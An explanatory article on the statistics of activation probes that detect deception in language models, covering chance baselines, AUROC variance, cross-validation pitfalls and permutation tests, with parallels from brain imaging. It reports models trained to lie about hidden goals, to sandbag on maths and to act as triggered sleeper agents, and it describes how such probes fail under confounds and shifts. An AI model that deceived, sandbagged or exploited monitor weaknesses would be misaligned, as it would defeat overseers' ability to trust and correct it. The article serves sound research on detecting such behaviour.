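# Chance baselines and circular analysis for activation probes that claim to detect deception in language models

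## What a deception probe is and what its score is meant to show

A deception probe is a small statistical classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally and scores how likely it is that the model is deceiving someone. AI safety researchers want such probes for monitoring AI systems in use and auditing them before release. Probes are appealing partly because they need few resources and leave the model unchanged, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truthfulness. They are also appealing because the text of an answer sometimes can't show whether it is deceptive. For example, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that give identical denials of having a hidden goal, though one of them does have it and is lying. A reader can't tell from the transcripts which model is lying, but the models' internal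 numbers may differ.

Published scores are often close to perfect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites scores from 0.96 to 0.999 for the best-known probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built in 2025. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Whether such a score is evidence of anything depends on what a much simpler method would score on the same examples.

### From text to activations

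A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps a running list of numbers, and each layer adds an update to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

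Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the list as it enters the layer, and the attention term adds information from other tokens. The MLP term then transforms each token's numbers separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the total after the attention step. The numbers in $h_\ell$ are the activations that most deception probes use. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that appears in many probe studies, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, so a 25-token answer produces about 16 million activations. A probe usually takes as input the activations from one layer, either at one token or averaged over a few.

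### Fitting a probe

For example, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. Under a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) describing a helpful assistant, the model answers that the evidence overwhelmingly confirms the landing was real. Under a system prompt describing a staunch conspiracy theorist, it answers that the government obviously faked the landing and filmed it in Hollywood. Someone building a probe labels the assistant's answer honest and the conspiracy theorist's answer deceptive, runs both through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer and token, such as the marker that ends the answer. Repeating this for a few hundred questions produces two sets of activations, one for each label.

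A linear probe scores a new answer with a weighted sum, $s = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds one weight per activation and $b$ is a constant. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes two common ways of finding the weights. Logistic regression searches for the weights that best predict the labels of the training examples. The other method subtracts the average honest activations from the average deceptive ones and uses the difference as $w$. For example, suppose there were only two activations instead of thousands, with an honest average of (2, 1) and a deceptive average of (4, 0). The weights are then (2, −1). With $b = 0$, the honest average scores 3, the deceptive average scores 8, and a new answer with activations (5, 1) scores 9, well on the deceptive side.

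Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt eight earlier linear probes and found that they differed most in their training data. One was trained on 129,776 chat responses that either repeat or contradict facts in the system prompt, and another on a single pair of answers, "yes" and "no", to the question of whether the model is a helpful AI. The probes also differ in which token they read. Builders commonly try many layers and keep the one that works best, which can inflate the score.

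### Testing it

A probe tends to do well on the examples that shaped its weights, so researchers judge it on held-out data, which played no part in building it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) generated about 5,000 answers for evaluation and another 3,000 for tuning their detectors. The two sets shared no trivia questions or system prompts. When there are too few examples to set some aside, researchers can use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat until each part has been the test set once, and average the five results. Researchers often use cross-validation to choose between settings too, and for that case Guassi Moreira and Silvers (2025), in *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, describe holding back a further set for one final test.

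Several measures can summarise a probe's test results. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it flags every answer that scores above a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the three deceptive answers (a true positive rate of 2/3) and one of the three honest ones (a false positive rate of 1/3). Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 4/6. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive and increases accuracy to 5/6, although the probe itself hasn't changed. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when one class is rare. If 95 answers in 100 are honest, a detector that flags nothing is 95% accurate. Cooney and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the mean of the success rates on lying and honest answers, which is 50% for such a detector.

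AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It can be computed by hand by comparing every deceptive answer with every honest one and finding the fraction of pairs in which the deceptive answer scores higher.

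| | Honest, 0.6 | Honest, 0.3 | Honest, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deceptive, 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deceptive, 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores don't discriminate between honest and deceptive answers, and 0 means that every honest answer scores higher than every deceptive one.

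Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be well above chance even when the probe's classifications are barely better than chance. Cooney and colleagues set their probes' thresholds so that about 1% of ordinary chat responses would trigger them. On models trained to hide something, their version of the Apollo probe then had a median AUROC of 0.75 and a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. The ranking still carried some information, but the threshold was no longer useful. When deception is rare, even a 1% false positive rate can make most alarms false. At that rate, a monitor that reads 10,000 messages, ten of them deceptive, will raise about 100 false alarms, so at best one alarm in eleven is real.

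### Lying, sandbagging and harmful intent

Papers on deception probes aim at three different targets, and their titles do not always make clear which.

Cooney and colleagues adopt a definition of lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues use the term "knowing falsehood" for a statement the model believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead, but strategic deception does. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. They distinguish it from error, hallucination and knowingly false statements made without that aim. Von Klinski and colleagues count the Moon-landing answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model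 says in its default role. But a model playing a conspiracy theorist on request may not be trying to fool anyone, so its answer may not be strategic deception, and researchers dispute whether such cases belong in a deception test.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, for example on a test of dangerous capabilities. A model can sandbag without saying anything false about itself, for instance by giving a wrong answer to a sum. Cooney and colleagues trained models to do badly on maths questions in English and normally in any other language. By their description, the test questions ask such a model directly about its hidden behaviour, such as whether it underperforms on English maths. Detecting a false denial means detecting a lie about sandbagging, which is a different task from recognising a deliberately wrong answer.

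Harmful intent is the hardest of the three to identify, because a model can try to cause harm without asserting anything. The closest well-known test used "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023. As Barez and colleagues recount, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a probe for these models from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, though its training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Smith and colleagues ask whether such a model intends anything or only has a conditioned reflex.

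### The same procedure in brain scanning

Neuroscientists were probing brain activity for more than a decade before anyone probed language models. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace the method to brain-imaging studies of the early 2000s. They define a probe, for both fields, as a supervised model that relates a system's activity to features the researcher has defined independently of that system. The brain-imaging version, fMRI decoding, uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small boxes of tissue called voxels. A decoding study trains a classifier to predict from the pattern across voxels what a person was seeing or doing. The linear classifier in Mahmoudi, Takerkart and colleagues (2012), in *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, has the formula of a linear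 probe, $w \cdot x + b$, with voxel signals in place of activations, and their review recommends the same held-out tests and AUROC. They also cite an early application to lie detection, a 2005 paper by Davatzikos and colleagues that used brain-activity patterns.

Brain imaging is a useful comparison because its data has many features and few examples. A conventional scan has more than 100,000 voxels, according to *Generative Embedding for Model-Based Classification of fMRI Data*. In *Neural classification maps for distinct word combinations in Broca's area*, a study of language processing, the classifier was trained on 20 brain images at a time and tested on four. When features outnumber examples, some weighted sum will separate almost any labelling of the training data, including a random one, so a perfect fit to the training examples is not evidence of a real pattern. Deception probes can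 have the same problem, for example when someone fits 8,192 weights to 500 answers. A probe built from a single pair of answers is a more extreme case than anything in brain imaging. Language-model researchers can at least generate more examples easily, which brain-imaging researchers cannot.

### Four claims behind one number

A good score shows, at most, that the activations contain information about the label. It does not show that the model uses that information, as Barez and colleagues and Ivanova and colleagues both point out. This may not matter for a detector, which can be useful without explaining the deception it detects. But readers commonly infer four further claims from a high AUROC, and each has its own alternative explanation. Ruling out one of these explanations doesn't rule out the others, so each claim needs its own comparison.

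One claim is that the score is not due to luck. If the six scores in the worked example were unrelated to deception, all 20 possible orders of the deceptive and honest labels would be equally likely. Two of them give an AUROC of 8/9 or better, so chance alone would match that probe one time in ten. The right comparison is the whole distribution of results that the procedure yields when there is nothing to find, which researchers can estimate by shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis (a permutation test).

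A separate claim is that the activations add information beyond what is in the text, or beyond what an untrained network would supply. The model computes its activations from the text, so whatever is obvious in the text can turn up in them. Neuroscientists call the corresponding mistake "decoding from the retina". Ivanova and colleagues explain that a classifier may be able to identify objects from activity in the retina, but that does not mean the retina recognises objects. A probe that picks out the sentence about a secret Hollywood set may be doing no more than a word counter could. The relevant comparisons are with a classifier that sees only the words, and with the same kind of probe fitted to a network with random weights.

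A probe's score is also meant to show that the signal is specific to deception. In the Moon-landing data, von Klinski and colleagues point out, the system prompt alone predicts the label perfectly, so a probe could succeed by recognising the persona. The persona is a confound, a property that varies along with the deception label and could explain the score. To separate persona from deception, they placed both the true and the false answers under the conspiracy theorist's prompt, and did the same for 14 other personas. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on role-play scenarios fell from an average AUROC of 0.941 to 0.819. Another of their eight probes fell only from 0.906 to 0.901, and a reader could not have told from the original scores which of the two to trust.

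The last claim is that the probe will work in new situations. Held-out examples from the same collection cannot test this, because they share its prompts, topics and style. Brain-imaging researchers use cross-classification, for example training a classifier on responses to sounds and testing it on responses to pictures (Hebart, Görgen and Haynes, 2015, *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*). Cooney and colleagues did the equivalent for lies. They compared models prompted to lie with models whose training had given them something to hide, and refitted the detectors to each trained model. Their own probe reads the model's activations at its reply to the question "did you lie?" Its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65, and the Apollo probe's fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When a prompt instead of training made the model conceal what it believed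 about the user's gender, the "did you lie?" probe recovered to 0.85, which suggests that the training had caused its drop. The Apollo probe stayed near chance, so a change in the kind of lie was enough to make it fail, even without the training.

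## Why chance is a range of scores and not 50 per cent

A probe that has learned nothing about deception will rarely score exactly 50%. Suppose it classifies 40 answers, half of them deceptive, and each verdict is a coin toss. The probability of getting exactly 20 right is about one in eight. Chance scores tend to fall further from 50% on smaller tests. A probe therefore has to beat the range of scores that chance is likely to produce.

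The claim that the verdicts have nothing to do with the labels is a null hypothesis, the dull explanation that a result must rule out. The scores it would produce, with their probabilities, form the null distribution. For accuracy on a balanced test set this is the binomial distribution, which also describes coin tosses. The probability of at least $z$ correct verdicts out of $n$ is

$$P(X \ge z) = \sum_{i=z}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

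A probe that guesses at random between two equally likely labels has a 7.7% chance of getting at least 25 of 40 answers right, and a 4.0% chance of getting at least 26 right. Researchers conventionally accept a result if chance alone would do as well at most 5% of the time, so the probe needs 26 right, or 65%. A score of 60% is weak evidence, since a useless probe does at least that well about 13% of the time. These figures assume that the 40 answers are independent, so they don't apply to 40 tokens taken from two answers.

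| Independent test answers, half deceptive | Lowest accuracy that passes the 5% test |
|---|---|
| 20 | 75% |
| 40 | 65% |
| 100 | 59% |
| 200 | 56.5% |
| 500 | 53.8% |

Published thresholds are easy to misread by one answer. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, list 62.5% for 40 samples, which is 25 correct answers, but a score has to exceed that figure, so the lowest passing score is 26. They calculated the figure with a software function that returns the smallest count whose cumulative probability is at least 95%. *From pronounced to imagined*, a study of decoding speech from brain waves, used the same function and got a threshold of 58.75%, or 47 trials out of 80. Chance alone produces 47 or more correct trials about 7% of the time, so the lowest passing score is 48, or 60%.

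### How far AUROC strays from 0.5

AUROC has a null distribution as well. With $n_1$ deceptive and $n_2$ honest examples, its variance for a useless probe is

$$\text{Var}(\text{AUROC}) = \frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_2}$$

For large test sets, the scores of a useless probe approximately follow a normal curve centred on 0.5, according to *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018). The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far those scores typically fall from 0.5.

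| Deceptive examples | Honest examples | Standard deviation | AUROC that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.092 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.092 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.53 |

A test with 510 examples, 10 deceptive and 500 honest, can be no more precise than one with 40. If the supply of honest answers were unlimited, each deceptive answer would outscore some fraction of them. For a useless probe, that fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The AUROC is the average of these fractions, so ten deceptive answers give it a variance of 1/120 and a standard deviation of 0.091. With only 500 honest answers the standard deviation is barely larger, so the size of the smaller class is what limits the precision.

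Having only ten deceptive examples is realistic. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as conflicting orders or broken tools, and had another model judge whether their reports to the user were deceptive. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the judge found ten deceptive runs among 466. Anyone testing a probe on those runs alone would have almost exactly the precision shown in the table's middle row.

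The variance formula assumes that honest and deceptive scores have the same distribution, which is a stronger condition than an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose every honest answer scores near the middle, while each deceptive answer scores either very high or very low, with equal probability. The true AUROC is 0.5, but the measured AUROC is the share of deceptive answers that scored high. With 20 deceptive answers, its standard deviation is 0.112, whereas the formula gives 0.092. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) derives a different variance estimate for such cases.

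Good scores need error bars too, especially when comparing two probes. *The Fermi–Dirac distribution provides a calibrated probabilistic output for binary classifiers* argues that any complete report of an AUROC should include a confidence interval. *Computation of the distribution of model accuracy statistics in machine learning* gives a rough estimate of the variance, $A(1-A)/n$, where $A$ is the AUROC and $n$ is the number of examples in each class. This tends to overestimate the variance. If $A$ is 0.8 and $n$ is 20, the standard deviation is about 0.09, so two probes that score 0.75 and 0.85 on separate tests of that size may well be equally good.

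### Scores from cross-validation

The binomial thresholds are right for a single fitted probe and a separate test set, but not for cross-validation, because its classifiers share training data. When researchers split the data into five parts, any two of the five classifiers have three quarters of their training examples in common, and each example that tests one classifier helps to train the other four. One odd example can push several classifiers in the same direction, so their errors are not independent.

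Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014) measured the effect on random data in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*. For each setting, they generated 10,000 data sets with 100, 50 or 30 trials and labels unrelated to the features, then counted how often the accuracy passed the 5% binomial threshold. If the binomial distribution were right, this would happen about 5% of the time.

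| Cross-validation scheme | Random data sets that passed |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (each trial is the test set once) | 8–10% |
| Ten parts, repeated ten times | 7% |
| Five parts, repeated ten times | 4–5% |
| Two parts, repeated ten times | 0–1% |

Shared training data widens the distribution, while repeating the procedure with new splits narrows it, and which effect is larger depends on the cross-validation scheme. The number of features also matters. With leave-one-out and 100 trials, 13% of random data sets passed the binomial threshold with 40 features, but only 2% did with 10,000. Activation probes usually have thousands of features, so the threshold may be too strict for them. When Noirhomme and colleagues instead tested each classifier on a separate data set, the accuracies followed the binomial distribution.

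The choice of test also changed their conclusions about real patients. Sixteen people with severe brain damage had tried to answer questions by concentrating on one of four words while electrodes recorded their brain activity. An accuracy reliably above 25% would have suggested that a patient could follow instructions. Three patients passed the binomial test, with accuracies of 50%, 50% and 57% on 14 trials each, but only one passed when the researchers built the null distribution by shuffling labels. In a brain-imaging study of Parkinson's disease, the binomial test was instead too strict. A balanced accuracy of 62% fell short of its 66% threshold but passed the shuffling test.

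Combrisson and Jerbi found fewer problems with the binomial formula. They ran cross-validation on 100 sets of random noise, varying the sample size from 24 to 500, and the binomial thresholds were close to those from shuffling. They accept, though, that the formula can be unreliable below about 100 samples. In small samples of noise, their classifiers reached accuracies of 70%, and changing the classifier or the number of splits did not prevent this. They got similar results with real brain recordings made just before a stimulus, so they could not contain information about it.

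All of those tests used data with no real signal. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, examined how wrong cross-validation can be when there is one. He simulated two overlapping groups that a linear classifier could tell apart 75% of the time, cross-validated the classifier on a small sample, and compared the result with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples. He also calculated the error bar that researchers often report, based on the spread of scores across the splits. The table compares that error bar with the range that contains the actual errors in 90% of the simulations, using 50 random splits.

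| Examples | Error bar from the spread across splits | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±3.4 points | ±15.3 points |
| 100 | ±2.0 points | ±8.1 points |
| 300 | ±1.1 points | ±4.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±0.6 points | ±2.1 points |

The usual error bar is about a quarter of the right size, because the 50 splits reuse the same examples but the formula treats them as 50 independent tests. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of chemicals, found that error bars for AUROC were often too narrow as well. Varoquaux's rule of thumb for accuracy is ±15 points for 30 examples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000, and more if the examples are correlated. Better training would not reduce the errors much, because they come from having few examples to test on. They were about the same when he replaced the fitted classifier with the best possible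 rule.

The same problem appears in real data. In a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans, the organisers scored every entry on two test sets, one of 30 people and one of 28, and the two scores commonly differed by up to about 15 points. Across 642 brain-imaging studies, the median sample size was 89, and small studies tended to report higher accuracies than large ones. One likely reason is that researchers publish only the lucky results. Another is that large studies include more varied patients, who are harder to classify.

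### When one class is larger

When classes are unequal in size, 50% is the wrong baseline for accuracy even before accounting for luck, because a classifier can beat it by always choosing the larger class. Training can produce such a classifier unintentionally. *Diagnostic biases in translational bioinformatics* describes one for breast-cancer data that had an average accuracy of 72.7% but identified 100% of one class and 0% of the other, so it had learned only which class was larger.

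A probe can pass a significance test against 50% and still score lower than a rule that gives every answer the same label. Suppose 75 of 100 test answers are honest and a probe gets 70 right. The binomial threshold for 100 answers is 59%, so the result looks significant, but labelling every answer honest would have scored 75%.

One remedy is to make the classes equal by discarding examples from the larger one. Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues (2016), in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, did this with brain scans, using 77 people with autism and 77 without. The other remedy is to report balanced accuracy, but this is noisier than plain accuracy when the classes are very unequal, because half of the score comes from the smaller class. If a probe guesses "deceptive" or "honest" at random with equal probability for 10 deceptive and 500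 honest answers, its plain accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points and its balanced accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points.

### Thresholds with few false alarms

A monitor needs a threshold that honest text seldom crosses. Researchers set it using control transcripts that they assume are honest, such as the ordinary chat responses that Cooney and colleagues used. If they have 300 controls and want a 1% false positive rate, they choose a threshold that three controls cross. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate then runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the monitor might raise between 20 and 290 false alarms on 10,000 honest messages. With 3,000 controls, the interval narrows to about 0.7% to 1.4%. Even if none of the 300 controls crosses the threshold, the true rate could still be 1%, since a probe with that rate would raise no false alarms on 300 controls about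 one time in twenty.

The number of deceptive examples limits the other half of the result, the share of deception that the probe catches. Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for explicit false claims on 332 runs by Google's Gemini, 37 of which contained such a claim. They fed the transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted the probe to its activations, so the probe reads the internal state of a model that is reading about the deception, not of the one that wrote it. The AUROC was 0.979. Luck is not a plausible explanation, since for 37 deceptive and 295 honest runs the standard deviation of a useless probe is 0.05. But the share of deceptive runs that the probe caught varied enormously with the threshold. (The confidence intervals in the table follow from the counts and assume independent runs.)

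| False positive rate per turn | Deceptive runs caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 8–35% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 40–73% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 91–100% |

A probe can have a high AUROC and a poor catch rate because a few high-scoring honest runs hardly affect the AUROC. Suppose three of the 295 honest runs scored higher than every deceptive run, and the other 292 scored lower than every deceptive run. The AUROC would be 0.99. Yet any threshold low enough to catch a single deceptive run would also flag those three honest ones, so the probe would catch nothing at a false positive rate below 1%.

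The percentages in the table's first and last columns also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues set the false positive rate per turn but counted detections per run, and runs in their benchmark average 16 turns. If false positives occurred independently across turns, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn runs. The AUROC of 0.979 shows that the actual share was much lower, because it allows only 2.1% of pairs of one honest and one deceptive run to be in the wrong order. At the 1% setting, 30 of the 37 deceptive runs scored below the threshold, so each honest run above it outscored at least those 30. At most seven of the 295 honest runs can therefore have crossed the threshold. The 5% setting caught every deceptive run, so the AUROC implies no such limit there, and the share of honest runs flagged could be far higher than 5%.

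## Shuffling labels to build a null distribution

A permutation test builds the null distribution from the study's own data instead of a formula. In *Session V*, a set of lecture slides on brain-imaging statistics, Hebart recommends it for cross-validated scores, where the binomial formula can fail. The test also has conditions, mostly about which labels may be swapped.

### The procedure

1. Run the whole analysis with the true labels and record the score.
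2. Shuffle the labels "honest" and "deceptive" among the examples.
3. Repeat every step that used the labels, including fitting the probe, choosing the layer and tuning any settings. Record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ shuffled scores.
5. Compute the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the true score}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a probe has a cross-validated AUROC of 0.71, and 12 of 999 shuffles score 0.71 or more. Then $p$ is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013, so a score this high would be rare if the activations had nothing to do with the labels. Borderline results need more shuffles, because with 999 a p-value that should be 0.05 can easily come out as 0.04 or 0.06.

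Repeating the analysis a thousand times is usually practical. The activations don't depend on the labels, so the language model needs to process the texts only once, and refitting a linear probe to stored activations is quick. A researcher who has already fixed a probe and is testing it on separate data can shuffle only the test labels, without refitting.

With cross-validation, researchers should shuffle the labels before they split the data. Etzel and Braver's *MVPA permutation schemes* contrasts this "dataset-wise" scheme with a "fold-wise" one, which reshuffles the labels in each round of cross-validation. The dataset-wise scheme keeps more of the structure of the real data. Under the fold-wise scheme, an answer can be labeled honest in one round and deceptive in the next, so the classifiers no longer share their training errors. Shared errors widen the spread of chance scores, so the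 fold-wise null distribution can be too narrow.

### Why the formula adds one

The added ones count the true labelling as one of the shuffles. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the true score is equally likely to take any rank among the $B + 1$ scores, so its chance of being the highest is $1/(B+1)$. This is also the smallest p-value that $B$ shuffles can give.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out what happens without the correction. If researchers simply use the fraction of shuffled scores that match or beat the true one, and accept results at or below a threshold $\alpha$, the probability that they accept a useless classifier is

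$$\frac{\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1}{B + 1}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, this is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, so the error hardly matters for a single test. It can matter a great deal for many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero. In the same way, someone who tests a useless probe at 80 layers, with 99 shuffles at each, should expect 0.8 zeros on average.

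### Which labels can trade places

Shuffling gives the right null distribution only if the shuffled data sets would be as likely as the real one when the null hypothesis is true. Statisticians call items exchangeable if reordering them does not change the probability of the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the permutation test as a test of exchangeability itself. A small p-value can therefore mean that the labels matter, or that the items were never exchangeable.

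Tokens from one response are not exchangeable with tokens from another. Each token's activations depend on the earlier tokens in the same response, so activations within a response resemble one another whatever the label. Responses to the same scenario also resemble one another, because they share a prompt, a topic and often whole phrases. If the probe happens to give one of these responses a high score, it will probably give the others high scores too.

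The error is largest when the scenario determines the label. Suppose three scenarios always lead to deception and three never do, and a model answers each of them 100 times. A useless probe gives nearly the same score to every answer from one scenario, and that score is unrelated to deception. Shuffling the 600 answers individually gives a null distribution with a standard deviation of 0.024, so a researcher would count any AUROC above 0.54 as better than chance. But the probe's actual AUROC depends almost entirely on how it ranks the three deceptive scenarios against the other three. Half of the 20 possible rankings give an AUROC of about 0.56 or more, so this useless probe would pass half the time.

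The remedy is to keep each scenario's answers together and shuffle the six scenario labels. There are 20 ways to assign three "deceptive" and three "honest" labels, and the true assignment is one of them, so even a perfect score has a p-value of 0.05. Drawing 10,000 random shuffles would not help, because they would repeat the same 20 labellings. If the scenarios are variations on a few templates, the labels must be shuffled by template instead, which leaves even fewer labellings.

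*The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* (Schreiber and Krekelberg, 2013) demonstrated the same problem with simulated brain scans. The simulated people alternated between two tasks in 32-second blocks, but their neural activity was random noise. Neighbouring scans looked alike because blood oxygen changes slowly, and they usually had the same label because they came from the same block. Across 1,000 data sets, shuffling the labels of individual scans produced too many false positives, while shuffling the labels of whole blocks produced the correct 5%.

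Hebart and colleagues use the term "chunk" for data that must stay together in cross-validation. A scenario is a natural chunk for a deception probe, both when splitting the data and when shuffling the labels.

### Shuffling within pairs

Some designs include both labels in every scenario. In the Moon-landing data, for example, each question has a pair of answers, one honest and one deceptive. The researcher swaps the labels within each pair independently, with probability one half. Differences between questions then affect both classes equally, and the design allows more labellings than one with the same number of scenarios but only one label per scenario.

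| Design | Possible labellings | Lowest p-value, fixed probe | Lowest p-value, probe refitted after each shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 scenarios, 3 deceptive | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 10 scenarios, 5 deceptive | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 6 honest/deceptive pairs | 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 10 honest/deceptive pairs | 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The values in the last column are twice as high because swapping every label and refitting the probe reverses the sign of its weights but leaves it separating the two groups exactly as well as before. Every labelling therefore has the same score as its opposite. *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes, 2015) reports the same effect in an experiment with five scanning runs, where swapping the labels in each run separately gave 16 distinct results instead of 32. With six scenarios split three and three, a refitted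 probe cannot reach the 5% level.

Several honest and several deceptive answers per scenario are better still. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover compared honest and deceptive responses that models had chosen themselves within the same scenario, and found AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.97 for four models. If each of six scenarios had five answers of each kind, there would be $252^6$ labellings, about 260 trillion. This count holds only if the ten answers in each scenario are independent samples from one prompt. If one system prompt produced the five honest answers and another produced the five deceptive ones, the labels must be shuffled by prompt, which leaves $2^6 = 64$ labellings.

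According to *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025), shuffling labels within groups is valid only if researchers form the groups without using the labels. Grouping answers by question meets this condition, but matching each deceptive answer with an honest one that looks conspicuously different violates it, because the matching depends on the labels.

The permitted shuffles must also form a group, so carrying out two of them in a row must give another permitted shuffle. Swaps within fixed pairs meet this requirement, but a rule that labels may move only between prompts whose lengths differ by at most ten tokens does not. With prompts of 100, 108 and 116 tokens, two shuffles can move a label from the shortest prompt to the middle one and then to the longest, but no single permitted shuffle can move it from the shortest to the longest. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) gives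 an example in which a distance limit of this kind causes an extreme excess of false positives, even though all the data are exchangeable. Its remedy is to build each shuffle from two steps, each with half the distance limit. Sorting the prompts into fixed bands by length and shuffling within each band is simpler and also works.

Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, warn against "balanced" shuffles for the same reason. In a balanced shuffle, half of the new deceptive group really was deceptive and half was honest. Using only these shuffles excludes the labellings most similar to the true one, which tend to score highly whenever the true labelling does so by luck, so the test produces too many false positives.

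### Testing many layers

A researcher who tries all 80 layers of a model and reports the best score has 80 chances to get a high score by luck, so each shuffle needs the same 80 chances. The researcher can correct for this by applying each shuffle to all the layers, keeping only the highest score, and comparing the best score from the real labels with the distribution of those maxima.

Suppose the best of 80 layers has an AUROC of 0.72. Of 999 shuffles, 9 reach 0.72 at that layer, and 120 reach it at one or more of the 80 layers. If the researcher had chosen the layer in advance, the p-value would be (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. Because the researcher chose the best of 80, it is (120 + 1)/(999 + 1), or about 0.12. The standard Bonferroni correction would multiply 0.01 by 80 to give 0.8, which is far too high here because neighbouring layers have similar activations and the 80 tests are far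 from independent. Using the highest AUROC across layers from each shuffle accounts for this automatically.

*Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* used this method for ten versions of a classifier, which kept between 10% and 100% of the connections between brain regions. It took the highest of the ten accuracies in each of 10,000 shuffles and compared all ten true accuracies with the distribution of these maxima. However, it reshuffled the training labels in every round of cross-validation (the fold-wise scheme), so its null distribution may have been too narrow.

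Instead of taking the maximum across layers, a probe study could count the layers with significant results. Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2019), in *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, asked people to choose one of two striped patterns to imagine, and tried to predict the choice from brain activity at 14 points in time around the decision. They counted the time points with significant results and used shuffled data to estimate the count expected by chance. In some brain areas they could predict the choice up to 11 seconds before people reported making it. Counting is better than the maximum at detecting a weak signal spread over many layers, but worse at detecting a strong signal at one layer.

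### Several people or several models

A claim about a group of people or language models needs a null distribution for the group. *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli* illustrates a widely used method that Stelzer and colleagues proposed in 2013. The researchers shuffled each participant's labels within each scanning run and recomputed the accuracy, repeating this 25 times. They then picked one of the 25 results at random for every participant, averaged the picks across participants, and repeated the draw 10,000 times to get a distribution of group averages. Etzel published working code for a group-level permutation test in *demo* (2015).

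Combining shuffles across participants lets researchers test a group even when no individual result could be significant. In the experiment with five scanning runs, each participant had only 16 distinct shuffles, so no participant could have a p-value below 0.06. Twelve participants together had $16^{12}$ combinations.

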